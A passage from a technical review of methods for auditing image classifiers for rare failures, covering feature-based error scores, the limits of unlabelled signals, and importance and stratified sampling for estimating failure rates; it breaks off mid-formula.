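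Lee and colleagues also add up the distance scores from several layers, using weights from a logistic regression on validation samples, so that version needs examples of what it should detect. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) traces part of the score's uneven performance to the lengths of the feature vectors, which don't vary as the assumed normal distribution predicts. It corrects for this by dividing each vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the normalized version has no settings to tune.

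*ShiftGuard* uses a simpler distance, measured to the mean of the predicted class instead of the nearest class mean. It scales each feature separately and ignores correlations between features, which suits a small reference set. The study's reference set had 931 correctly classified images, too few to estimate a 512 × 512 covariance matrix well.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The normal model is often wrong. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of each class for normality, and they failed. Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

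1. Divide the penultimate feature vector of every training image by its length, and store the results.
2. Do the same for the new image and compute its distance to every stored vector.
3. Use the k-th smallest distance as the score.

The experiments used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. The threshold can be set without unfamiliar images, for example by accepting 95% of familiar ones. The method measures unfamiliarity, so a missed pedestrian whose features lie among those of training vehicles would still get a low score.

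Shin and Kim's CANARY method adapts the neighbour distance to find the classifier's errors. They keep only the training images that the classifier got right and remove the 512 directions in which the features vary most, because the classifier's confidence already reflects most of the class information in those directions. On ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of the 768 dimensions. The score is the distance to the 100th nearest neighbour within the predicted class, so every class needs at least 100 correctly classified training images, which a rare class may not have.

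CANARY then combines this distance with the maximum softmax probability. It turns each signal into a percentile among correctly classified validation images, giving s_r for the distance and s_m for the softmax value, and computes

S(x) = w ln s_m(x) + (1 − w) ln s_r(x).

A low value suggests an error. Shin and Kim choose w on labelled validation images, and it is the only number that CANARY learns from known errors.

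### Comparing the predicted class with the others

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, divide one distance by another. Their Trust Score first discards, within each class, a chosen fraction of the training images that lie in the sparsest regions. It then finds the closest remaining image in every class and computes

T(x) = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class.

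A value below 1 means that the closest training image belongs to a class other than the predicted one, so the prediction may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the data, a low score means that the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. They note that this does not guarantee that the score predicts misclassification. If a pedestrian at dusk looks just like a signpost, even the best possible classifier will sometimes be wrong, and a classifier that agrees with it will make the same mistakes.

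They also found the score less useful in high-dimensional feature spaces. Images C and D in the table suggest one reason. With ordinary Euclidean distances to the class means, the ratio is 1.22 for C and 1.09 for D, so D looks less trustworthy even though it almost certainly shows a vehicle. D's second feature lengthens both distances, which moves their ratio towards 1. In a network with hundreds of features, many could have this effect.

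An auditor can adapt the ratio to one type of confusion by always measuring the distance to the class of interest. For missed pedestrians, the score would be the distance to the predicted class divided by the distance to the nearest training pedestrian. Computing this score requires labelled pedestrians from the training set but no examples of missed pedestrians.

*Surprise adequacy* is a similar idea from software testing. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, define two versions. The likelihood version places a small bump at the features of every training image that the classifier assigns to the predicted class, averages the heights of the bumps at the new image to get a density f(x), and computes

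LSA(x) = −log f(x).

To reduce the cost, it uses one layer and drops the neurons whose activations hardly vary. The distance version finds x_a, the nearest training image with the same predicted class, and then x_b, the training image nearest to x_a with a different predicted class:

DSA(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x_a)‖ / ‖φ(x_a) − φ(x_b)‖.

DSA measures the second distance from x_a, while the Trust Score measures it from the new image. *MetaSel* (2025) also lists a version based on the Mahalanobis distance.

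*A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (2021) warns that the choice of layer can greatly change the results, and an auditor without labelled events has little basis for choosing. Computing time also grows with the size of the training set. Comparing a million pool images with a million training images could take 10¹² distance calculations, although Sun and colleagues note that approximate search can find neighbours among billions of images within milliseconds.

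### Commonality and rare subclasses

A class may be common in the training data while some kinds of image within it are rare. Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019), in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, look for these rare subclasses by counting active neurons. Let c_ij be the number of training images of class j that activate neuron i of the penultimate layer, and let α_i(x) be 1 if image x activates that neuron and 0 otherwise. If the classifier assigns x to class j, its commonality score is

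score(x) = Σ_i α_i(x) c_ij / Σ_i c_ij.

Suppose the vehicle counts for three neurons are 900, 800 and 50. An image that activates the first two scores 1,700/1,750 ≈ 0.97, while one that activates only the third scores 0.03. The score takes very little compute, but it ignores which neurons activate together, so an image that activates all three scores 1 even if no training vehicle did so.

Paterson and colleagues showed volunteers the 25 lowest-scoring and 25 highest-scoring images of a class and asked what distinguished them. For the digit 4, eight of nine groups noticed that the low-scoring images had a closed, triangular top, and only 377 of the 5,842 training fours had this shape. For cats, six groups noticed light-coloured fur, which fewer than 10% of the training cats had.

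However, light-coloured cats no longer stood out among 25 randomly chosen cats that the classifier got wrong. The score had identified a rare kind of cat that did not account for most of the errors. This result would be useful to an auditor looking for such a subclass, but less useful to one looking for misclassified cats. Low-scoring images did, however, have higher error rates in both of the paper's datasets.

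### Linear probes

A linear probe is a logistic regression on the features:

P(event | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·φ(x) + c))).

To fit a probe, the auditor labels images as events or non-events and chooses the weights w and the constant c that make those labels most likely. Because the probe estimates the probability of the event, it can give low scores to strange but harmless images. It can also learn that a particular direction in feature space corresponds to pedestrians whom the classifier mistakes for vehicles.

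The difficulty is finding enough events. At an event rate of 0.001, a random sample of 5,000 labelled images contains about five events on average and has a 12% chance of containing two or fewer. The auditor has to fit 513 numbers from these events, one weight for each of the 512 features and a constant.

With only five events, a probe can separate them perfectly from the other images even if the features contain no information. Suppose the 512 features are independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the auditor uses the sum of the five events' feature vectors as the probe's weights. Each event then scores around 512, because its own features are part of the sum. The 4,995 other images score around 0 with a standard deviation of about 51, so the highest of them should reach only about 190. The probe's AUROC is therefore 1 on the labelled sample, but 0.5 on new images.

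If an event occurs in only a few predicted classes, excluding images from the other classes yields more events for the same number of labels. If all the events are among the 5% of images classified as bicycles, labeling 5,000 of those images yields about 100 events, instead of the five expected from 5,000 images drawn at random from all classes.

*Regularisation* prevents extreme weights by adding a penalty on large ones, usually a constant times ‖w‖². With a very strong penalty, the probe ranks images along the line from the average non-event to the average event, but an average of only five events is still mostly noise. Suppose events differ from other images by three standard deviations in one feature, and the other 511 features are irrelevant. The right weights would give an AUROC of 0.98, but the strongly regularised probe reaches only about 0.73 with five events and 0.95 with 100. The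 penalty also pushes every predicted probability towards the sample's event rate, so the auditor must recalibrate the outputs before using them as probabilities. Choosing the penalty's strength is difficult with five events, because five-fold cross-validation leaves about one event in each test fold.

*Using fewer features* works better if the auditor picks the right ones. In the same example, a probe on five features that include the informative one would reach about 0.98 with five events. Without that feature, it would do no better than chance. The auditor can reduce the risk of leaving it out by using inputs that summarise many features. *ShiftGuard* fits a regularised logistic regression to three numbers per image (the maximum softmax probability, the entropy and the distance to the predicted class). The classifier was wrong about 7% of the time, so the 1,000 labels used for fitting included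 76 classifier errors. At an event rate of 0.001, finding 76 events by random sampling would take about 76,000 labels.

The logits are another short list of inputs, at least when there are few classes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) trains a small network on the logits to predict whether the classifier is right, which gives a learned output score. If a probe on internal features beats the maximum softmax probability, an auditor should therefore also try a probe on the logits before crediting the internal features.

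*Class-balanced data* supplies more events. Kim and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on surprise values to 1,000 normal test images and 1,000 adversarial images, altered to make the classifier fail. Software can produce any number of adversarial images, but researchers have to find natural failures. Repeating or reweighting the same five events balances the classes without adding information.

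Extra events from the developers' test set or a special collection add information, but they may differ from the events in deployment. If most of the extra pedestrians came from a different camera, the probe could learn to recognise the camera. Events that the auditor found by labelling high-scoring images will over-represent the kinds of failure that the score already detects. Balancing also changes the prior, so the probe's probabilities must be corrected for that change before they apply to the pool.

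A more flexible detector does not remove the shortage and can be unstable. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) treats the activations of successive layers as a signal and learns to detect errors from it. The detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 79.0 ± 25.3% over three training runs. If 25.3 is a standard deviation, the worst run must have scored about 50% or lower, since no run can exceed 100%.

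### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder tries to split the activations into recurring patterns, a few of which are active at a time. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applies one to a classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft. The classifier's last feature stage gives 49 vectors per image, one for each position on a 7 × 7 grid, and each vector h has 768 entries. The autoencoder turns each vector into 8,192 new features z, nearly all of them meant to be zero or small, and then reconstructs the original:

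z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the mean squared difference between ĥ and h plus 0.01 times the average size of the entries of z. It needs no event labels.

Sharma then inspected the 50 image patches that activated each feature most strongly. Some features corresponded to recognisable parts, such as landing gear or the windows of business jets. Others were *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. One responded mostly to the fairings under the wing, but also to various parts of the fuselage.

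An auditor could look in the same way for a feature that responds to people partly hidden by bicycles, and use its largest value in each image as the score. This requires human judgement but few labelled events. Searching all 8,192 features for the ones that best match five known events would make the shortage of labelled events a problem again. If each feature were active on a fifth of all images, independently of the event, two or three would be active on all five events by chance.

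Sparse autoencoder features don't necessarily improve distance scores. When Shin and Kim used a sparse autoencoder in CANARY in place of principal components, the AUROC of the distance score fell by about two percentage points. They attribute the drop to the autoencoder representing images of the same class with different features, which moves images that should be neighbours farther apart.

### Clusters of similar failures

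Failures often share a cause, such as night-time images or an unusual camera angle. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, look for such groups in chest X-rays with a method adapted from an earlier one called Domino. Each labelled image i has an embedding u_i (a list of numbers that describes it), a true label y_i and a prediction ŷ_i. The method fits clusters S_j by maximising

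Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) P(u_i | S_j) [P(y_i | S_j) P(ŷ_i | S_j)]^γ.

The first terms favour clusters of similar images, and the bracket favours clusters with consistent labels and predictions. A larger γ gives more weight to the bracket. Liu and colleagues set γ to 10 and allowed at most five clusters.

The auditor can use the clusters to score an unlabelled image. For each cluster, the auditor multiplies the probability that the image belongs to it, judged from the image's embedding alone, by the cluster's event rate, then adds up the results. This works only if the labelled images contain enough failures to form a cluster. Liu and colleagues used test sets of 300 images and made sure that 20% belonged to the failing group. Even so, with noisy labels and embeddings of the metadata alone, more than half of the runs produced no valid cluster. Results improved when they raised the share to 30%.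 At an event rate of 0.001, 300 random images would contain no events about three times out of four.

### The classifier's own features and external encoders

Liu and colleagues assume no access to the classifier's internals, so they take their embeddings from BioMedCLIP, a separate model trained on biomedical images and text. BioMedCLIP is a biomedical version of CLIP, which learned from captioned images to place images and descriptions in a shared space. An auditor can use CLIP to measure how close each road image is to the phrase "a photo of a pedestrian" in that space, then label the images that are close to the phrase but that the classifier assigns to another class.

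Using CLIP may find missed pedestrians that can't be detected from the classifier's own features. Because the extra information comes from CLIP's training data, a good result would show that a second model can help check the first, not that the classifier's internal features contain more information than its outputs. The second model may still miss the same pedestrians as the first. The fair comparison is with the output of another pedestrian classifier.

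In *DECIDER*, Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues combine the classifier's internal features with CLIP's. A language model lists visual attributes of each class, such as whiskers and pointy ears for a cat. They then build a second version of the classifier by aligning its features with those attributes in CLIP's space, and treat disagreement between the two versions as a sign of failure. The score needs no labelled failures, but it depends on both the audited network and CLIP, so its results cannot show how much either contributes. They contrast their approach with an earlier method that fits a failure detector directly to the features of a vision-language model. That method needs a carefully tailored calibration set, which is often unavailable in practice. If the score has to be learned, the auditor therefore still needs to find labelled failures, even with an external encoder.

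## What internal features can add to the outputs in principle

In principle, the best score computed from the internal features φ should be at least as good as the best score computed from the outputs. The logits are z = Wφ + b, so every output score g(z) is also a feature score, g(Wφ + b). An auditor with access to the features can therefore use any output score, as well as many other feature scores.

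The best feature score is the true probability of the event given the features, r(φ) = P(event | φ). With only the logits, the best available score is the average of r(φ) over all the images that share those logits. The variance of r then splits into two parts:

Var[r(φ)] = Var[P(event | z)] + E[Var(r(φ) | z)].

The last term is what the features add. It is never negative, and it is zero only when images with the same logits always have the same event probability.

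By the data processing inequality, processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about something else. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, state this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For the auditor, it means that the internal features φ carry at least as much information about the event as the outputs z, or I(event; φ) ≥ I(event; z). Turgeman and Tirer also prove that, with two classes, the best possible classifier on the full signal makes no more errors than the best possible classifier on the processed signal.

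### Testing the premises

The argument holds only if the logits can be computed from what the auditor has kept. The full penultimate vector meets this condition, but most internal-feature scores reduce that vector to a summary. A Mahalanobis distance, for example, is a single number from which the logits cannot be recovered, so it can easily do worse than the margin. CANARY discards most of the feature dimensions. The argument applies to it only because it adds the softmax value back, and only if it combines that value with the remaining features in the best possible way.

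It also requires both scores to be the best for the same population. A feature score that the auditor fits to the developers' test set may not beat an output score on deployment images.

The inequality shows where information may exist, but it doesn't measure how hard that information is to extract. Taken literally, it implies that the raw image is a better choice than either the outputs or the features. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) derives the same inequality for any feature of an image and observes that using the raw data would seem best. But the best score on pixels is close to a perfect pedestrian detector, and an auditor who had one wouldn't need to pay for labels. The inequality also limits what the features can add. If a pedestrian image has exactly the same features as a typical vehicle image, no score computed from those features can separate the two.

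### Directions the last layer ignores

A classifier with two features and two classes might have a vehicle logit of φ₁ + φ₂ and a pedestrian logit of −φ₁ − φ₂. Images with features (1.5, 1.5), (3, 0) and (10, −7) would all get logits of 3 and −3, and a vehicle probability of 0.998. Moving along the direction (1, −1) changes both features but not the logits, even though changing either feature alone would change the logits.

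The ignored directions are the vectors v for which Wv = 0, known as the null space of W. With N features and C classes, at least N − C of these directions are linearly independent, so a ResNet-18 with 512 features and four classes has at least 508.

If a network has more classes than features, its penultimate features may contain no information that its logits lack. ViT-B/16, for example, has 768 features and 1,000 ImageNet logits, so the auditor can generally recover the features from the logits by solving linear equations. A probe on all the logits could therefore in principle match any probe on the features. The maximum softmax probability alone still discards most of this information.

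*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers changed an image drastically while confining the change in its features to the ignored directions (the null space). The result looked like none of the training images, but the classifier's confidence stayed the same. The experiment led to a score called NuSA, which is the length of the part of the feature vector that affects the logits, divided by the length of the whole vector. In the two-feature example, NuSA is 1 for (1.5, 1.5), 0.71 for (3, 0) and 0.17 for (10, −7).

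ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines a similar measurement with the logits. Its purpose is to recognise unfamiliar images, and it works as follows:

1. Move the origin of the feature space to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, so that the logits become W(φ − o).
2. Collect the shifted features of a sample of training images (200,000 in the experiments) and find the D directions that account for most of their squared length. These span the *principal space*.
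3. For a new image, compute the *residual*, the part of φ − o that lies outside the principal space, and take its length ρ(x).
4. Multiply the length by a constant α, the average largest logit of the training images divided by their average residual length. The product is a virtual logit for an extra class, "unfamiliar".
5. Add the virtual logit to the real ones and apply softmax. The score is the probability of the extra class:

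ViM(x) = exp(αρ(x)) / [exp(αρ(x)) + Σ_c exp(z_c)].

The constant α puts the residual on the same scale as the logits, since softmax could otherwise make it negligible. ViM ranks images in the same order as αρ(x) plus the energy score, so it is an output score with a correction from the features. Suppose α is 2.5 and two images have the same logits as image A (4.0, 1.0, 2.5 and 0.5). If their residual lengths are 1 and 2, their ViM scores are 0.15 and 0.68, but any output score would be the same for both.

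However, ViM's residual covers the directions in which training features are small, and these are not exactly the directions in the null space of the last layer's weights. If the training images vary a great deal between day and night, the direction of that variation will be in the principal space and the residual will exclude it, even if it has no effect on the outputs.

The residual is also a length, so it weights all its directions equally, whether or not they help identify event images. Suppose it has 508 directions of independent noise with variance 1, and event images are shifted by three standard deviations along one of them. A score that used only that direction would have an AUROC of 0.98. The squared length has a mean of 508 and a standard deviation of about 32 for ordinary images, and the shift adds only 9 to the mean, so the AUROC of the length is about 0.58. To get the higher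 AUROC from the features, the auditor has to know which direction to use.

### A toy case

Suppose one road image in 100 has strong glare from a low sun. The classifier is wrong on 8% of these images and on 0.02% of the others. Glare was equally common in every training class and the network learned to classify all its training images correctly, so the last layer had no reason to use it. For a pool of a million images, the numbers are:

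| | Images | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| With glare | 10,000 | 8% | 800 |
| Without glare | 990,000 | 0.02% | 198 |
| Whole pool | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 998 |

Suppose the 1% of images with glare contain 80% of the errors, and the margin has the same distribution in images with and without glare and is unrelated to errors within each group. The margin's AUROC for detecting errors is then 0.5, while a score that only records whether an image has glare reaches about 0.90. If the auditor labels 1,000 images with glare, about 80 will be misclassified, compared with about one in a random sample of 1,000 from the whole pool.

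Those 80 errors alone do not give the overall rate, because another 198 errors are scattered among the 990,000 images without glare. An auditor who labelled only glare images and assumed that the others had no errors would report 0.0008 instead of 0.001. The example is also designed to favour features. If glare reduced the margin even slightly, an auditor using the margin would find some of the glare errors too.

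### When the outputs are already enough

The classifier in the toy case would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every prediction a confidence of 0.999, because it is right 99.9% of the time. But that accuracy is an average over two groups of images, one on which it is right 92% of the time and another on which it is right 99.98% of the time.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies this kind of variation, called *grouping loss*. In its example, 60% of the people given a cancer risk of 0.6 by a classifier have cancer, but the rate is 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another. Recalibration can't fix this, because everyone with the same old score gets the same new one.

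Outputs are sufficient when the grouping loss is zero for the event, which happens if the softmax values are the true class probabilities given the features. For two classes, *Discriminative calibration* (2023) similarly proves that the label is independent of all the features once the best possible classifier's probability is known. With true class probabilities, the pedestrian probability would already be the best score for missed pedestrians. Prior correction preserves this under label shift. The auditor needs only the pedestrian probability to be right, and only on images that the classifier assigns to another class.

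Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 ImageNet classifiers by grouping images according to the confidence of the top prediction. They used half of the images to train a decision tree that split each group by the network's penultimate-layer features, then measured on the other half how much accuracy differed between the resulting regions. For most networks, accuracy differed substantially on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes, even after recalibration. Results were similar on corrupted photographs, but there was little or no difference on ordinary ImageNet validation images.

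This suggests that features add most when deployment images differ from the training images. For an auditor, though, the comparison has two limitations. It held only the top confidence fixed, so some of the information in the features may also have been available from the other logits. It also measured errors of all kinds, so it could easily miss a rare kind. In the toy case, a feature isolates 80% of the errors, but the grouping loss is only 0.00006, or 6% of the confidence's mean squared error of about 0.0010, so a developer looking at the average would hardly notice the feature.

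### The cost of learning the score

The data processing argument compares the best possible scores, but the auditor has to learn r(φ) from a few events. Turgeman and Tirer show that learning from limited data can reverse the ranking. They consider two classes whose features are normally distributed and uncorrelated, with equal variances. A classifier estimates the mean of each class from labelled images and assigns new images to the nearer mean. They then reduce the number of features while preserving the distance between the true means. According to their approximation, the smaller set of features gives a lower error rate for any finite sample with equal numbers of labelled images per class.

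Their formula gives the following error rates when the two means are three standard deviations apart:

| Labelled images per class | 512 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 22% |
| 100 | 15% | 7.8% |
| 10,000 | 6.8% | 6.7% |

The best possible error rate is 6.7% with or without the extra features. With 10,000 examples per class, the extra features barely raise the error rate, but with five per class they nearly double it. Turgeman and Tirer also find that, with large samples, reducing the features helps more as the training data become less balanced. The most imbalanced data they simulate have one example of the smaller class for every four of the larger, and rare events produce far greater imbalance.

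Tests on real networks agreed with the theory. In one, Turgeman and Tirer added noise to images from a subset of ImageNet, then compared a network trained on the images with a small network trained on 256-number summaries of them. The small network made fewer errors, and its advantage grew and then shrank as the number of labelled images increased. The encoder that produced the summaries was trained on unlabelled images, which an auditor with a large pool also has.

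This supports using a few logits instead of hundreds of features only if the logits keep the relevant information. Turgeman and Tirer's reduction keeps everything that separates the two groups, but a classifier's last layer learns to keep what separates vehicles from pedestrians, which may not separate errors from correct predictions. In the toy case, the last layer keeps nothing useful for detecting errors, so a probe on the logits would fail no matter how many labels it was trained on.

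A good guess about the cause can considerably reduce the number of labels needed. If the auditor suspects glare and labels 50 images with glare, the chance of finding at least one error is 98%. If glare had no effect and the error rate were 0.1%, as elsewhere, the chance would be 5%. Testing 508 directions with 50 images from the extreme end of each would take about 25,000 labels, and about 25 irrelevant directions would show at least one error by chance.

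### Neural collapse

The features might also have little left to reveal. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that, when training continues after a network already classifies all its training images correctly, its penultimate features settle into a simple pattern. They called this *neural collapse*. *MahaVar* (2026) and *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) describe its four properties:

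- The features of all images in a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means become equally long, measured from their common centre, and as far apart in angle as possible.
- The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The classifier's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

If collapse were complete for deployment images too, every image's features would equal one of the class means. With four classes, the means differ in only three dimensions, and the weights use all three, so the features would not vary in the 508 ignored directions. All images classified as vehicles would also have identical logits, so neither kind of score would contain any information beyond the predicted class.

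In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that the features of new images don't collapse onto their class means. They measured the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between class means. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this ratio collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. They also argue that new images could never all land on the mean of their correct class, because the features would then give a perfect classifier even after training on ten images.

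Deployment images therefore keep some variation within each class, and even a small variation can be informative because a probe can give it a large weight. However, in experiments by Hui and colleagues, features that had collapsed more on the training set worked less well for a new task. Predicting a rare event is a new task for the network, so training for longer may make its features less useful to an auditor. The researchers also found preliminary signs of collapse in earlier layers, so using features from one of those layers may not avoid the problem.

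Studies disagree about how collapse affects the recognition of unfamiliar images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that features close to collapse make these images harder to separate, and that normalising the feature vectors partly helps. *NECO* (2023) cites a study that found the opposite. Neither result settles how collapse affects error detection on familiar kinds of image.

### What no unlabelled signal can settle

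An auditor needs labels even with a very good feature score. In *The Verification Tax*, Jason Wang (2026) proves a similar result for calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. Two worlds can have the same images and classifier but different true labels, so that predictions with a confidence of 0.999 are right 99.9% of the time in one world and 92% of the time in the other. The logits, the features and every other signal computed from the model are identical in both. Any method without labels must therefore give the same answer in both, so in at least one of them its error is at least half the difference between the two calibration errors.

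Knowing the model's weights, architecture and training data doesn't remove this problem. Wang argues that such access helps only if it narrows the possible patterns of miscalibration to a family with a few unknown parameters. For example, an auditor might know that temperature scaling would completely remove the miscalibration. The auditor would still need labels to estimate the temperature, but fewer than for an arbitrary pattern. Wang says that with 10,000 labels this knowledge reduces the estimation error by a factor of about 20, but the formula in the paper gives a factor of only about 1.7.

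These are worst-case theorems in a preprint by one independent author, who tested them on language models and text benchmarks, not on image classifiers. One corollary is also stronger than its proof supports. According to the corollary, for any calibration error δ, every label-free estimator can be wrong by at least δ/2 on some case whose true error is δ. But an estimator that always answered δ would be right on all such cases. The proof shows only that an estimator can't be accurate both on those cases and when the calibration error is zero.

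The two-world argument is sound, and it also applies to event rates. If an auditor has only unlabelled images and model signals, rates of 0.001 and 0.002 can both be consistent with everything observed. Averaging a feature score over the pool gives an event rate only if the auditor assumes the score is calibrated on that pool. Adding a second model such as CLIP doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because CLIP could be wrong about the same pedestrians. Earlier tests of CLIP may make that unlikely, but those tests relied on labels.

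The theorems leave open whether features can help in choosing which images to label. In Wang's data, confidence was positively correlated with accuracy for all three language models tested on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, although it predicted the size of the calibration gap poorly. The theorems also do not imply that an event rate is as hard to estimate as calibration error once labels are available, because an event rate is a single average, like accuracy, whereas calibration error depends on the gap at every level of confidence. For a model with a 16% error rate on MMLU's 14,042 questions, Wang calculates that the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 0.006 for accuracy and 0.028 for calibration error.

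If the error rate in the toy case depends only on glare, there are two unknown numbers, the rate with glare and the rate without it. The features can sort the images into the two groups, but the auditor needs labels from both to estimate the rates.

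## Turning a score into an estimated rate

If the auditor labels high-scoring images more often than others, a plain average of the labels will overstate the event rate. Importance sampling and stratified sampling, which survey statisticians have used for decades, both correct for this. *Active Risk Estimation*, by Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, applies the same idea to evaluating a fixed model by choosing which items in a pool to label.

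### Importance sampling

The auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the score of every image in the pool.
2. Convert the scores into selection probabilities q_i, one per image, that add up to one.
3. Draw n images with these probabilities, allowing repeats.
4. Have the images labelled, and record z_i = 1 for an event and z_i = 0 for anything else.
5. Divide each z_i by N·q_i, where N is the size of the pool, and average the results:

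estimate = (1/n) Σ z_i / (N q_i).

Simple random sampling gives every image a selection probability of 1/N, so N·q_i is the ratio of image i's selection probability to that baseline. If an image is five times as likely to be selected as it would be under simple random sampling, an event on it counts as a fifth of an event.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the score is. On any draw, image i comes up with probability q_i and then adds z_i / (N q_i). Multiplying the two and summing over the pool gives

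Σ q_i · z_i / (N q_i) = (1/N) Σ z_i,

which is the pool's event rate. The selection probabilities cancel, so it doesn't matter whether they have anything to do with failures. The auditor only has to know them exactly, fix them before seeing the label, and give every image that might be an event a probability above zero.

A poor score costs precision instead. With p for the event rate, the variance of the estimate is

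(1/n) [ (1/N²) Σ z_i / q_i − p² ].

When q_i = 1/N, this equals p(1 − p)/n, as in simple random sampling. Only events contribute to the sum, and those the auditor was less likely to select contribute more.

An auditor who wants the share of pedestrians missed, rather than the event rate, can divide the weighted estimate of missed pedestrians by a weighted estimate of all pedestrians. This changes the best selection probabilities, because correctly classified pedestrians also affect the ratio. *Active Estimation of F-Measures* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2010) derives the best probabilities for the F-measure, another ratio of this kind.

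### Why the square root

An auditor who knew which images were events should select only those. In practice the auditor has at most a probability r_i that image i is an event, so the sum to minimise becomes Σ r_i / q_i, where q_i is the probability of selecting image i. If r_i / q_i² differs between two images, moving a little selection probability to the one with the larger value lowers the sum. At the optimum this ratio is therefore the same for every image, so q_i is proportional to √r_i. An image that is a hundred times more likely to be an event should get ten times the chance of selection.

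Sampling in proportion to r_i itself does not reduce the expected variance. If q_i = r_i / (Np), every term r_i / q_i equals Np, and the expected variance is p(1 − p)/n, the same as with simple random sampling. The auditor would find many more events, but the few with low scores would have weights large enough to cancel the benefit.

The rule assumes that the score is a calibrated probability. Many scores aren't, and for those the auditor has to choose a power of the score that comes close to √r_i.

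### Stratified sampling

The auditor can also sort the pool by score and cut it into groups, called strata. Stratum h holds a fraction W_h of the pool and has an unknown event rate p_h. The auditor labels n_h images at random in each stratum and adds up the observed rates, weighted by W_h. The variance is

Σ_h W_h² p_h (1 − p_h) / n_h.

For a fixed total of n labels, the variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to W_h √(p_h (1 − p_h)). This is *Neyman allocation*, and it brings the variance down to

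(1/n) [ Σ_h W_h √(p_h (1 − p_h)) ]².

When events are rare, √(p_h (1 − p_h)) is almost √p_h, so the square-root rule appears again.

Take the running pool of a million images with 1,000 events, and suppose that the top-scoring 5% holds 95% of them. That stratum has 50,000 images and 950 events, a rate of 0.019. The other 950,000 images contain 50 events, a rate of about 0.000053. The two terms in the bracket are 0.00683 and 0.00689, and the square of their sum is 0.000188. For simple random sampling the corresponding figure is 0.000999, so the label saving is 5.3. The auditor needs about 19,000 labels for a relative standard error of 10%, instead of 100,000. The same calculation for other scores gives:

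| Share of events in the top 5% | AUROC | Best share of labels there | Label saving | Label saving with a 50:50 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.875 | 31% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 50% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 69% | 9.9 | 8.6 |

(The AUROC values assume that the events are spread evenly within each stratum.)

Neyman allocation requires the stratum rates, which the auditor doesn't know, but the last column suggests that dividing the labels equally between the two strata works nearly as well in these cases. Allocating them in proportion to stratum size loses almost all the benefit of using the score. In the 95% case, it puts 950 of every 1,000 labels on low-scoring images, and the saving drops to 1.02.

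### Low-scoring events dominate

Under Neyman allocation, each stratum's share of the variance equals its share of the labels. The 5% of events that the score missed therefore account for half of the variance in the 95% case, and the missed 20% account for 69% in the 80% case.

These events have little effect on AUROC. Going from 95% to 99% raises AUROC by only 0.02 but nearly doubles the label saving. This matters when choosing between output and internal-feature scores, because the events with low output scores are largely the classifier's confident errors. An internal-feature score that catches some of them could save many labels even if its AUROC is barely higher.

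A score that finds more failures than another with the same AUROC can still be worse for estimating the failure rate. Suppose a score spreads all the failures evenly over the top quarter of the pool, with none below it. Its AUROC is 0.875, the same as in the 80% case, but if the auditor knows that the other images are safe, its label saving is 4.0 instead of 2.5. However, labeling 1,000 images from the top quarter would find only about 4 failures, compared with 16 from the top 5% of the 80% score.

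### One event with a tiny probability

Owen (2018) warns in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. In a finite pool, the variance stays finite as long as every event has a nonzero chance of being selected, but it can still be very large.

Suppose one missed pedestrian has such a low score that its selection probability is 10⁻⁹, a thousandth of the uniform value. If it is drawn in a sample of 1,000, it counts as 1,000 events and adds 1 to the estimated rate, so the auditor reports that the classifier fails on every image. This happens in about one audit in a million, but it adds 10⁻⁶ to the variance, as much as all 1,000 events in the dataset together contribute under simple random sampling.

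If 100 of the 1,000 events had probabilities this small, nearly every audit would miss all 100 and report a rate near 0.0009, with an interval that looks reasonable, so the auditor would have no warning. The estimate is unbiased only because about one audit in ten thousand overestimates the rate by enough to offset the underestimates in the rest.

The usual protection is to mix in uniform sampling:

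q_i = τ/N + (1 − τ) q′_i,

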